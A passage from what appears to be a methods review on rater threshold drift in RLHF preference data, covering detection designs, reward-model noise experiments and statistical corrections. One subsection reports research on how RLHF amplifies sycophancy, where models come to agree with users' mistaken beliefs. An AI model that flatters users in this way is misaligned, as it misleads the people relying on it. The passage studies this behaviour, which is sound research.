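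*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a similar term to the Bradley–Terry model. The term includes a number for how much each annotator favours responses with a particular attribute, such as being long. This number affects a comparison only if exactly one response has the attribute.

They prove that the votes can show how much more one annotator favours length than another, provided that shared comparisons link the annotators, but not how much the annotators favour it on average. If everyone's bias towards length rose by some amount and the true value of length fell by the same amount, the probability of each vote would stay the same. The data alone therefore can't show whether longer answers are better or whether everyone merely likes them.

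The theorem treats each annotator's bias as fixed, but it also applies if we count the same rater in the morning and in the afternoon as two annotators. Given enough shared comparisons, we could then tell from the votes how much the rater's taste for length had changed, but not which taste was right.

### When drift averages out

A reward model receives only the text of prompts and responses, not the rater's identity or the time of day, so it can learn the effects of drift only where they coincide with something in the text. Ferrara and colleagues prove a version of this: a language model can absorb a bias that all annotators share, but not the differences between them, because those depend on who voted.

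If thresholds drift independently of the content, the reward model can't link the drift to any feature of the responses, so the drift acts much like noise. For example, if the queue is shuffled and the threshold varies around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimated differences in quality shrink by about 7%, but good responses still rank above poor ones.

As with the Bing judges, adding raters averages out individual drift but not drift they share. If 100 raters each have a threshold that is off by 0.4, their average is typically off by 0.04 when the errors are independent and by the full 0.4 when the errors are all in the same direction.

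Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under lasting strain, for instance from reading disturbing material, may all come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Their paper sets out this hypothesis and a way to test it, but contains no data from raters.

Suppose a strained rater is δ more likely to prefer the supportive response, and a share f of all labels comes from strained raters. The overall probability of preferring that response is then

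p = p₀ + f·δ

where p₀ is the probability without strain. If a fifth of the labels are affected and strain adds 15 percentage points, a probability of 50% becomes 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the estimate of 53% more precise without bringing it any closer to 50%.

Shared working conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference data, so the figure of 48 is only an illustration.

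Prompts about abuse or self-harm cause this kind of strain and also call for emotional support, so a reward model could learn to favour effusive sympathy on just these prompts.

### Model version, topic and batch

Developers often change several things at once. For Llama 3, Meta collected preference data in six rounds. As the model improved, Meta gave annotators more complex prompts that targeted the model's weaknesses. The model, the prompts and the date of the judgements all changed between rounds, so a difference in labels from one round to the next could come from any of them or from the raters.

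The effect of drift also depends on how much developers mix data from different rounds. Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model on all its preference data, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation (DPO). A threshold that moved between rounds but stayed steady within them would therefore have affected mainly the reward model's data. Because annotators compared two responses side by side, only the boundaries between strengths of preference could have drifted.

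Projects that ask yes/no questions have less protection. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of responses and also answered structured questions about individual ones. Two of these questions stayed in use throughout: whether a response was an unjustified refusal, and whether it was "templated", meaning it repeated a familiar pattern or phrase.

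Keeping the same questions prevents one source of change, but annotators still decide how repetitive a response must be to count as templated. Someone who has read thousands of responses from earlier versions may recognise a pattern sooner, and so judge the newest version more templated even if it is no more repetitive. Nie and colleagues also trained a model to predict users' thumbs-up reactions and used it to select training data. Those reactions also depend on each user's private threshold for approval.

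For *Llama 2*, when Meta had a new model, it sampled responses from both the new and the previous model in the next round of annotation. It did this to check that the new model had not become worse, but it also meant that raters judged both models' responses during the same period. Any threshold shift between rounds then affects both models equally, so it is not confused with a difference between model versions.

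### A model that improves

Rater fatigue coincides with a new model version only by coincidence of scheduling. A better model could itself cause another kind of drift, if raters apply "bad" to a wider range of answers as bad answers become rarer.

Bad answers can quickly become rare. During the *CharacterFlywheel* project, the share of responses that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. The drop in the coloured-dot experiments was larger, from 50% to 6%, but ended at almost the same base rate.

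Suppose 30% of an early model's answers and 5% of a later model's are bad, and raters have a sensitivity (d′) of 2. If their threshold for flagging stays midway between good and bad answers, they flag 36% of the early answers and 19% of the later ones. If the threshold drops by 0.13, the largest drop in the blood-cell experiment, they flag 23% of the later answers instead of 19%. Nearly all the extra flags, about 3% of the later model's output, fall on acceptable answers. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to penalise harmless features of the newer answers.

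This prediction is untested for judgements of model outputs, and its direction is uncertain. With regular accuracy feedback, raters might instead become more reluctant to call an answer bad. They would then miss more of the remaining bad answers, and the model would seem to have improved more than it had.

### An experiment with swapped choices

Developers could ask raters to check their own labels, but raters may not notice when a recorded choice is wrong. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 paid participants recruited through Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, with a heading that labeled it as their choice.

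Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In an experiment published in 2005, participants chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

The written reasons suggest that people's memories were better than the 91% implies. In 42 trials, participants praised something that appeared only in the swapped response. In 69 trials, their reasons matched the response they had originally chosen, even though they did not report a problem. Another 71 reasons were too vague to trace to either response. Some people may have noticed something odd and decided not to mention it.

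The experiment also provides little evidence about how stable preferences are. Participants never made the choice again, and the software had recorded their original click before the swap. The rejected response appeared alone and without a label, whereas many annotation tools keep both responses on the screen. The result does suggest that raters would be poor at spotting errors in their own past labels, including those caused by a shifted threshold.

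### Training on flipped labels

Wu then examined how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the result, one based on DeBERTa, a text-processing model with 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion.

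The margin, which is the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses, shrank quickly. According to a curve fitted to the results, the smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. These errors were in addition to those already in the data, which Wu estimates at 10–15%.

Accuracy hardly moved. This is the share of 8,552 unaltered test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score.

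| Share of labels flipped | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

A short calculation explains why the two measures come apart. If people truly prefer A with probability p and a share s of the labels is flipped at random, A wins with probability

p′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

For p = 80% and s = 20%, p′ is 68%. The apparent gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A is still the favourite. Random flips move every comparison towards 50%, but they don't reverse any preference unless more than half the labels are flipped. Below that level, they shrink the margin without changing which response is ahead, which is all that accuracy depends on.

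Besides affecting the size of the margin, flipped labels made the reward models less useful for choosing between responses. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the response each reward model scored highest, and scored the selections with a reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of selection declined as the share of flipped labels rose. At 50% it was practically zero, although that reward model's own scores for the selected responses still rose with the number of responses available. Reward models trained on noisier labels also relied more on length. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 for unaltered labels and 0.29 at 30% flipped.

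Errors on close pairs were the most harmful. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared in both models. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This seems worrying because threshold drift mainly affects borderline cases, though drift would change only some of their labels. Wu flipped all the close pairs, so the reward models trained on labels that were consistently wrong for those pairs.

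### Why random flips are an imperfect stand-in for drift

In the earlier example, the 0.4 rise in the threshold changes about 16% of version 2's labels from "approve" to "reject". Nearly the same share of flipped labels halved the smaller model's margin, but the two kinds of error have different consequences.

Random flips change labels in both directions, whereas a stricter threshold only adds rejections. If raters judge both versions before and after the threshold rises, both receive extra rejections and their ranking stays the same. If raters judge only version 2 after the rise, the wrong version ranks higher. Random flips at any rate below 50% would not, on average, cause this reversal. A given share of changed labels can therefore do more or less harm than Wu's experiment suggests.

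Wu's data were also forced choices, where a pure threshold shift would not have flipped any labels, so the experiment is closer to what would happen if raters became careless. Its most useful lesson for drift is that monitoring accuracy can miss the damage, since a reward model can lose half its signal while its accuracy falls by only a few points. If the test labels contain the same drift as the training labels, accuracy may not fall at all.

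### How training amplifies a shared bias

A small bias in a reward model can become a large one in the language model trained with it. How large depends on λ, the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. If the training finds the ideal solution, an error of Δr in the reward difference between two responses multiplies their odds by

exp(Δr/λ)

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this to the shift from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to an extra reward of 0.12. With λ = 0.5, the favoured response becomes 1.3 times as likely relative to the other. With λ = 0.1, it becomes 3.3 times as likely, so two responses that would have been equally common would appear in a ratio of 77 to 23.

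Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when such a bias grows, using responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief. If training pressure is weak, agreement becomes more common when agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If it is strong, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can be enough to make agreement more common. The effect is largest when the starting model often produces both kinds of response, and almost vanishes when it nearly always produces the same kind.

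The gap in reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response, because only these show how raters value agreement. A few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement, so agreement may not earn the higher reward even if raters prefer it in most pairs.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory with public reward models. For each question that contained a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, agreement became more common on these questions as the number of answers grew, and less common on the others. The reward gap thus predicted the direction of the change, but the experiment did not show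 that human raters caused the gap.

To test how strongly a known annotator bias would affect a trained model, Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured responses signed with a woman's name, and trained language models on their votes with DPO. Before training, the model signed with women's and men's names about equally often. After training, it used a woman's name with a probability of 96%. A method that gives extra weight to groups of annotators whom the model serves badly removed less than a tenth of this shift, because nearly all the simulated annotators shared the bias.

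They also used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 real annotators, who tended to prefer longer answers. DPO made the smaller of two models write answers about 96 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of a word). The annotators favoured visual formatting just as strongly, but the trained model used barely more of it. A shared preference in the labels therefore doesn't guarantee a large change in behaviour. The preference for length may also be partly justified, since longer answers are sometimes better.

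None of these biases came from drift, but the mechanism would be the same if drift created a reward gap. Suppose that version 2 in the earlier example also writes in a recognisable style. With a steady threshold, a classifier trained on the approvals would learn a reward advantage of 0.48 for that style. With the threshold 0.4 higher for version 2, it would learn a disadvantage of 0.16. At λ = 0.5, training on the distorted labels would cut the odds of that style to 0.7 times their starting value, whereas training on the steady-threshold labels would raise them to 2.6 times.

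## Study designs that can detect drift

Suppose raters approve 50% of responses in the first half of a project and 45% in the second. Either the responses got worse or the raters' threshold rose. In the psychometric function, the chance of approval depends on q − t, where q is a response's quality and t is the threshold, so lowering q has the same effect as raising t. If impressions follow a bell curve, q − t fell by about 0.13 standard deviations, but we can't tell from the approval rates whether q or t changed. To find out, a project has to keep the items comparable over time.

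Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes the same problem with automated judges. Many companies have a language model score their product's answers, and the provider may update that model without notice. Li proposes having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people labelled beforehand. Changes to the product cannot affect these scores, so if the scores shift, the judge must have changed. The same reasoning applies to human raters, except that people remember items they have already read.

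| Design | What it detects | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random item order for each rater | A trend over a session or project | All items are ready at the start, and raters who stop early resemble those who continue | Almost nothing |
| Repeated items | A change in one rater's labels for the same item | The rater does not remember the first label | One extra label per repeat |
| Reference items throughout a session | Changes in threshold and in sensitivity, separately | Raters treat them like any other item | Expert labels, plus the raters' time |
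| Overlap between batches | A shift from one batch to the next | The same raters judge the shared items both times | One extra label per shared item |
| Old and new model outputs judged in the same period | A real difference between the models | Drift affects both equally, and raters do not know which model wrote what | Fresh labels for old outputs |
| Balanced left/right position | A preference for one side, and any change in it | Raters cannot guess which model is on which side | Nothing, or double the labels if every pair appears both ways |

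### Random order and hidden repeats

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) combined the first two designs. Two of the researchers judged whether 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers were annoying. Each saw the items in a different random order, in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers.

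One annotator found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. The other annotator's rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0%, with no trend inside either batch. The two batches contained different items, so the rise alone does not prove drift. But the first annotator's steady rate suggests that the second batch was no more annoying than the first, and that the other annotator had become more willing to use the label. The evidence is weak because the two annotators rarely agreed on which uses were annoying.

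The repeated items could not establish whether the threshold had drifted. The annotators gave the same label both times to 76% and 84% of them. For the annotator whose rate jumped, two repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed from it. The standard test for paired labels uses only the items that changed, and it can reach significance at the 5% level only if at least six changed, all in the same direction. The repeats also compared labels from early and late in the same batch, whereas the jump came between batches.

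Random order still protected the study's main comparison, between uses from 2019 and 2026 papers, because a change in an annotator's threshold would have affected both. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that such comparisons are less exposed to drift than the absolute rates.

Giving each rater a separate order also keeps fatigue from affecting everyone's labels for the same items, which is why *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) randomised the order across its three raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a balanced Latin square, which spreads fatigue and order effects evenly over the ten models compared, whereas simple shuffling does so only on average.

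### How many labels a test needs

The number of items needed to detect a change of size δ is roughly

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. V measures the random variation in the comparison, and δ is the size of the change, which is 0.05 if approval falls from 50% to 45%.

If the two blocks contain different items, V is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.50. The project then needs about 1,560 labels in each block, or 3,120 in total. If raters judge the same items twice, V is approximately the share of items whose label changes. If 15% change (10% from "approve" to "reject" and 5% the other way), the project needs about 470 items and 940 labels.

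Repeating items reduces the number of labels needed because differences between items cancel out, but the reduction depends on how consistent the raters are. If 24% of labels change, as they did for the less consistent annotator in the "rather than" study, the number of items needed rises to about 750. If 50% change, a rater's two labels for an item are practically unrelated, and repeating items has no advantage over using new ones.

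These figures hold only if every label is independent. But raters drift by different amounts, so one person's labels tend to change together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk correct for this in the standard way, multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. If the uncorrected requirement were 20 raters supplying 78 labels each per block, a correlation of 0.02 would multiply it by about 2.5, so the project would need about 51 raters.

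Checking the data too often with a standard test creates false alarms. Li simulated the common practice of running such a test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. A project can avoid this by fixing the dates of its tests in advance, or by using a method designed for continuous checking. Li's method works like a gambler who bets that the judge has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone looks. With this kind of test, Li detected a real update of a judge model in all 60 runs.

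### Reference items by block

Repeated items show that a rater's labels changed, but not whether the rater became stricter or less able to tell good responses from poor ones. Reference responses known to be good or poor can distinguish between these two changes. The table follows two imaginary raters through a session.

| Part of session | Rater A: good items approved | Rater A: poor items approved | Rater B: good items approved | Rater B: poor items approved |
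|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 84% | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| Middle third | 76% | 10% | 76% | 24% |
| Last third | 66% | 5% | 66% | 34% |

Both raters approve fewer and fewer good items. Rater A also approves fewer poor ones, which means the threshold c has risen, from 0 to 0.6, while d′ has stayed at 2. Rater B approves more poor ones because d′ has fallen from 2 to 0.8 with c unchanged.

With 25 good and 25 poor reference items in a block, the margin of error for the decision threshold c is about 0.4 either way. Detecting a rise of 0.3 between two blocks with 80% power takes about 200 items of each kind per block. One rater cannot judge that many in an ordinary session, but 20 raters could if each judged ten of each kind per block. Reference items are therefore better at detecting a shift that raters share than one person's drift.

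### Overlap between batches and model versions

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* shows how an overlapping item can change a conclusion. In two waves, typically about three weeks apart, 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas on a scale from 0 to 10. Without telling them, the experimenters included the same human-written idea in both waves. Ratings of the AI's ideas rose by 0.29 points after the system had learned from the first wave, but ratings of the unchanged human idea rose by 0.44. After subtracting each person's change on the human idea, the AI's apparent gain became an estimated loss of 0.16 points (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

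The rise of 0.44 could be due to chance (−0.12 to 1.01), so the experiment does not prove that standards drifted. It also cannot rule out a modest improvement in the system. The correction is very noisy because each person rated only one repeated idea. Using four would halve the random error but make the survey longer.

Shared items can reveal drift only if the same people judge them each time. In the third annotation round of *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Adding this person raised the team's average from 27% to 40% with no change in anyone's threshold.

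A project that compares model versions can have raters judge the old outputs again alongside the new ones. In the earlier example of a better model that seemed worse, raters approved 50% of version 1's responses in the first round and 46% of version 2's in the second. If they also rejudged version 1 in the second round, they would approve 34% of its responses. Version 2 is therefore 12 percentage points better, and the 16-point drop for version 1 measures the drift.

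### Position on the screen

For side-by-side comparisons, software can put each model on the left in half of the comparisons. The share of choices for the left then shows how strongly raters favour that side, and comparing this share across blocks shows whether the preference has moved. Small movements are hard to detect, and detecting a rise in left choices from 51% to 53% would take about 9,800 comparisons per block.

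Projects have to balance presentation order before collecting ratings. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences for text and audio, notes that binary ratings cannot be adjusted for order afterward and recommends continuous ratings for audio.

### How checks affect the raters

A rater who remembers a repeated item may copy the earlier label, which hides drift. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each rater's items repeats, separated from the first showing by at least 20 other items and preferably placed in a different session. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, and 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. If 15% of labels change on the second showing, 500 repeats are just enough to detect a shared five-point fall in approval.

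They also recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats and 85% agreement, the margin of error is about ±16 percentage points. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to notice a rater who answers at random, but far too few to measure that rater's drift.

Longer gaps between repeats weaken raters' memory of their first labels but leave more time for learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts before and after a long annotation project. Agreement between a person's two sets of labels averaged only 0.44, where 1 is perfect. Some of the changes may have been corrections, but repeats alone cannot show which label is better. Repeated exposure can also change the judgement. One annotator in the "rather than" study reported that the phrase grew more annoying with each encounter.

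Raters have good reason to look out for reference items. On the Microsoft labelling platform that Thomas and colleagues describe, a rater who disagrees too often with the recorded labels can lose access to the work. A rater who recognises a reference item may take special care over it and appear more consistent than they are. Drawing reference items from the ordinary queue and retiring them after use makes them harder to spot.

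Reference items also change the mix of good and poor answers in the queue. Suppose 5% of the answers are poor, and the project replaces one item in ten with a reference item, half of them poor. Poor answers now make up 9.5% of the queue. Since thresholds depend on the base rate, the extra poor answers could move the threshold that the reference items are meant to measure. Keeping the mix constant at least prevents this effect from looking like a trend.

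Accuracy feedback on reference items can shift raters' thresholds. Researchers who want to measure drift should therefore withhold the results until the session ends. If they want to correct drift, they can give feedback during the session, but the reference items will then no longer show how raters behave without feedback.

### Breaks, session limits and training

Breaks restored the performance of Mackworth's radar observers and partly reset the recall rate of mammogram readers. But *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of shift schedules, describes the findings on how long to work without a break as apparently contradictory, possibly because the jobs studied are so different.

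Fatigue may affect annotators less than radar watchers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that mammogram readers avoided the usual decline in performance partly because the images stay on the screen and readers can take as long as they need. They cite a study that found only limited evidence of a decline among 22 airport baggage screeners, who also set their own pace. Annotators usually control their pace too, though they may be less motivated than doctors looking for cancer.

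*Response drift across frontier large language models* capped sessions at 60 evaluations and told raters to take breaks, but did not test whether these measures helped. The mammogram data suggest that such a cap would have limited benefits. Nearly half of the fall in recalls over 200 women came within the first 40, so stopping at 60 would have prevented only about half of the fall.

Before the main task, the same evaluation had participants practise on five questions with rated examples and reach at least 80% agreement with experts. The audio study used a practice round and a meeting about disagreements. Such training can bring raters' starting thresholds closer together, but neither study measured whether they stayed close. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Regular calibration essays reportedly work well for full-time GRE markers, but students in the coloured-dot experiments who were only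 told to stay consistent still drifted. Retraining can also move thresholds abruptly, so a project should log when it happens.

Some projects look for signs of fatigue before they intervene. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, and agreement between annotators fell. Longer runs may mean people have stopped thinking, but a change in the mix of labels can also lengthen them. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels. If one label rises to 60% and the others fall to 20% each, the average becomes 1.8, even if the annotator considers every item carefully.

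A more elaborate method assigns items according to each annotator's mood and fatigue. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, found that this reduced errors in simulations where annotators were programmed to perform worse as they tired. The result shows that the method can exploit this pattern, but not whether real annotators follow it.

### An audit for the effects of strain

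The designs above need access to the raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and propose an audit that outsiders could run on finished models to look for the emotionally supportive style they expect strained raters to reward.

| Subject | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Exposure | The longer raters work with distressing material, the more they prefer unconditional validation |
| Type of prompt | The emotional style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions |
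| Differences between models | Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts |
| Validation and advice | Affected models spend much more of a reply validating feelings than steering the user towards advice or resources |
| Borderline safety prompts | Affected models tend to offer support where others refuse |

Only the exposure prediction concerns the raters, and testing it requires companies' private records. To test the other predictions, the audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures features such as the number of validating phrases, how early the first one appears, and the ratio of validating sentences to those that redirect the user.

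Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet run their pilot, which would compare three training stages of one open model, Tülu 3 8B, to see whether the measurements are reliable. The pilot cannot test the effect of strain on human raters, because GPT-4o judged the new comparisons used in that model's preference training.

A clear result from the full audit would still have other explanations, since a company may deliberately train its model to sound warm. Rating logs would provide more direct evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that their hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and instruction changes. The best test would randomly assign distressing and neutral prompts to raters, then give everyone the same comparisons. They note that such an experiment needs ethical review because it could harm participants.

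### What to record

Thomas and colleagues end their analysis of Bing's raters with six recommendations:

1. Release work at the same time whenever possible, and for all versions of a system together.
2. Have raters judge some documents at more than one time.
3. Show each system equally often on the left and on the right.
4. Mix queries within a session, consider a cap on the number of labels, and limit switching between tasks.
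5. Measure differences between judges and consider adjusting for them.
6. Report any such effects, and how well the countermeasures worked.

The second recommendation reflects their own experience, because only relabelling revealed that the sudden drop in Bing's quality score was temporary. The case for mixing queries is weaker. Mixing may discourage raters from comparing similar documents, but in the Bing data, labels resembled the session's first label even though the topics were already mixed.

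Most of these checks can be done after the fact only if the dataset contains the right information. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, timestamps are often available, rater identifiers less reliably so, and records of breaks and workload rarely. A minimal record for each label would have six fields.

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Rater | Comparing each person's labels with their own earlier ones |
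| Time | Finding shifts linked to the hour, the day or a change in instructions |
| Position in session | Separating time on task from time of day |
| Side of the screen | Measuring a preference for left or right |
| Batch | Distinguishing a shift between batches from a gradual trend |
| Model version | Comparing versions that raters judged in the same period |

A pseudonym is enough to identify the rater. The position should include everything the rater has judged since their last break, including work for other projects, because the tenth item on one task may be their hundredth of the day.

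## Statistical corrections for drift

Projects often have to use the labels they already have because collecting them again would cost too much. They can estimate how far each rater's threshold moved and adjust for that when they convert labels into estimates of quality. This works only if something in the data distinguishes a stricter rater from a worse batch of answers.

### A model with a moving threshold

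Most corrections build on one model of approve/reject labels:

P(label = 1) = Φ(θᵢ − τⱼ(t))

Here θᵢ is the quality of response i, and τⱼ(t) is the threshold of rater j at time t. This is the psychometric function again, with the random variation in the rater's impressions set to 1 and the threshold allowed to change over time.

If approvals fall between Monday and Tuesday, the cause, as noted earlier, may be worse answers or stricter raters, and this model fits both explanations equally well. We can take any function of time, f(t), and add it both to the quality of every answer judged at time t and to every threshold at that time:

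(θᵢ + f(t)) − (τⱼ(t) + f(t)) = θᵢ − τⱼ(t)

Every predicted probability stays the same, so collecting more labels of this kind does not help. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable.

Having raters judge some of the same answers on both days solves the problem. Each shared answer has only one quality, so f must have the same value on Monday and Tuesday. If enough shared answers link all the periods, f must be a constant, which only moves the zero point of the scale. Reference items also provide these links.

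Correcting for drift by randomizing the order of answers assumes that early and late answers are equally good on average. Randomization is more powerful if each rater gets a separate order, because one rater then judges early what another judges late. Comparing their ratings of the same answer reveals drift even when all raters drift the same way over a session, but not a shift that affects a whole day if everyone judges that answer on the same day.

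### Centring scores within a session

The simplest correction subtracts a rater's average score in each session from that session's scores. In the example below, a rater scores three answers in the morning and three in the afternoon, and becomes one point stricter after lunch.

| | Morning | Afternoon, equally good answers | Afternoon, better answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 7, 5, 6 | 6, 7, 5 | 8, 9, 7 |
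| Score given | 7, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 4 | 7, 8, 6 |
| Session average | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Centred score | 1, −1, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |

If raters score answers one point lower in the afternoon than in the morning, centring, which subtracts each session's mean score, removes the drift when the answers in both sessions are equally good on average. With an average quality of 6 in both sessions, an answer of quality 6 gets a centred score of 0 in each. If the afternoon answers average 8 instead, an afternoon answer of quality 8 gets the same centred score as a morning answer of quality 6. The original scores put the afternoon answers one point too low relative to the morning's, and centring puts them two points too low.

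The error in the original scores equals the drift, while the error in the centred scores equals the difference in average quality between the sessions. Centring therefore helps only when the drift is larger than that difference. Repeating a single item would avoid the problem in this example. If the rater rescored the morning answer of quality 6 after lunch and gave it a 5, we would know to add one point to every afternoon score.

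Even with random order, average answer quality differs between sessions by chance. If answer quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 and each session has 20 answers, the difference between two session averages has a standard deviation of 0.47. If thresholds typically moved by only 0.3, centring would then add more error than it removed.

A partial correction is safer. The best share of the observed difference to remove is

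drift variance / (drift variance + chance variance)

With 20 answers per session, the share of the estimated drift to correct is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.225), or 29%. With 200 answers per session, it rises to 80%. The more elaborate methods also correct less when the evidence for drift is weak.

### Rasch models of severity

Researchers who study exam marking usually estimate severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989. It extends the opening model to scores with several levels. If an essay has quality θ and the rater has severity τ, the log odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 are

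ln[P(k)/P(k − 1)] = 1.7(θ − τ − dₖ)

where dₖ is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. The factor 1.7 makes the logistic curve almost match the normal one, so with two levels this is nearly the same as the opening model. Take an essay with θ = 0.5 that will get either a 3 or a 4, with a step difficulty of zero. A rater with a severity of 0 gives it the 4 with a probability of 70%, and a rater with a severity of 0.5 does so with a probability of 50%.

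The model also needs fixed zero points. The version in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* makes the difficulties of the exam questions sum to zero and assumes that pupils' abilities follow a normal distribution.

Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, reviews earlier ways of adding time. One adds a single term for each period, which shows whether raters became stricter on average but not whether one became stricter while another relaxed. Another gives each rater a separate severity in each period but treats these values as unrelated, so Monday's estimate contributes nothing to Tuesday's. Uto links them in a Markov chain, in which each value depends on the one before:

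τⱼ,ₜ ~ Normal(τⱼ,ₜ₋₁, σⱼ)

A period can be an hour, a day or a session in which the rater scores several essays. The standard deviation σⱼ measures how much rater j drifts from one period to the next. If a rater scores few essays on Tuesday, the estimate for Tuesday stays close to Monday's, much as in partial centring.

In simulations where two raters scored each essay, the Markov chain reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28, but the error in the essays' estimated quality fell only from 0.57 to 0.55. The error in quality matters more for preference data, since people usually collect it to learn about the answers rather than the raters. Both models in the comparison let severity change over time, so the simulations do not show how much accuracy a project would lose by ignoring drift.

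Uto also had ten people grade 134 student essays over four days, a quarter of them each day, with the essays in a different random order for each person. Uto told three more raters to drift. The table gives the estimated severity of these three and of two ordinary raters, on a scale where essay quality has a standard deviation of about 1.

| Rater | Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
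| 11 | Become stricter each day | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 12 | Become more lenient each day | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| 13 | Alternate between lenient and strict | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 |
| 4 | None | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| 9 | None | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 |

The model recovered all three instructed patterns, so it can detect large movements in real scores. Of the ten ordinary raters, who had no such instructions, eight moved by 0.2 or less over the four days, and Rater 4 moved the most, by 0.58. The ordinary raters' average severities were up to 1.3 apart, so for most of them drift was again much smaller than the lasting differences between raters.

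The results also depend on the analyst's prior assumption about σⱼ. In a simulation with few ratings per essay, assuming almost no drift understated real changes, while assuming that strong drift was common made stable raters look erratic. Uto recommends comparing several assumptions when the analyst has no prior knowledge of the raters.

### Correcting for the preceding item

A rater's threshold can also shift in response to the previous item instead of drifting gradually. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) represents this shift with a coefficient ρ for each rater. When the previous item has quality θ, the rater's expected severity towards the next one rises by ρθ. A positive ρ produces contrast and a negative ρ produces assimilation. The model also lets raters become better or worse at telling items apart over successive ratings,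 but it has no term for a gradual trend in severity.

Simulations show what such a correction gains and what it costs. When the artificial raters did react to the sequence, including these terms reduced the error in estimated quality from 0.89 to 0.75, or by 15%. When they did not, the same terms raised the error from 0.71 to 0.74, because the model partly fitted noise. (These figures are for quality with a single peak in its distribution, and each is an average over only ten simulated datasets.)

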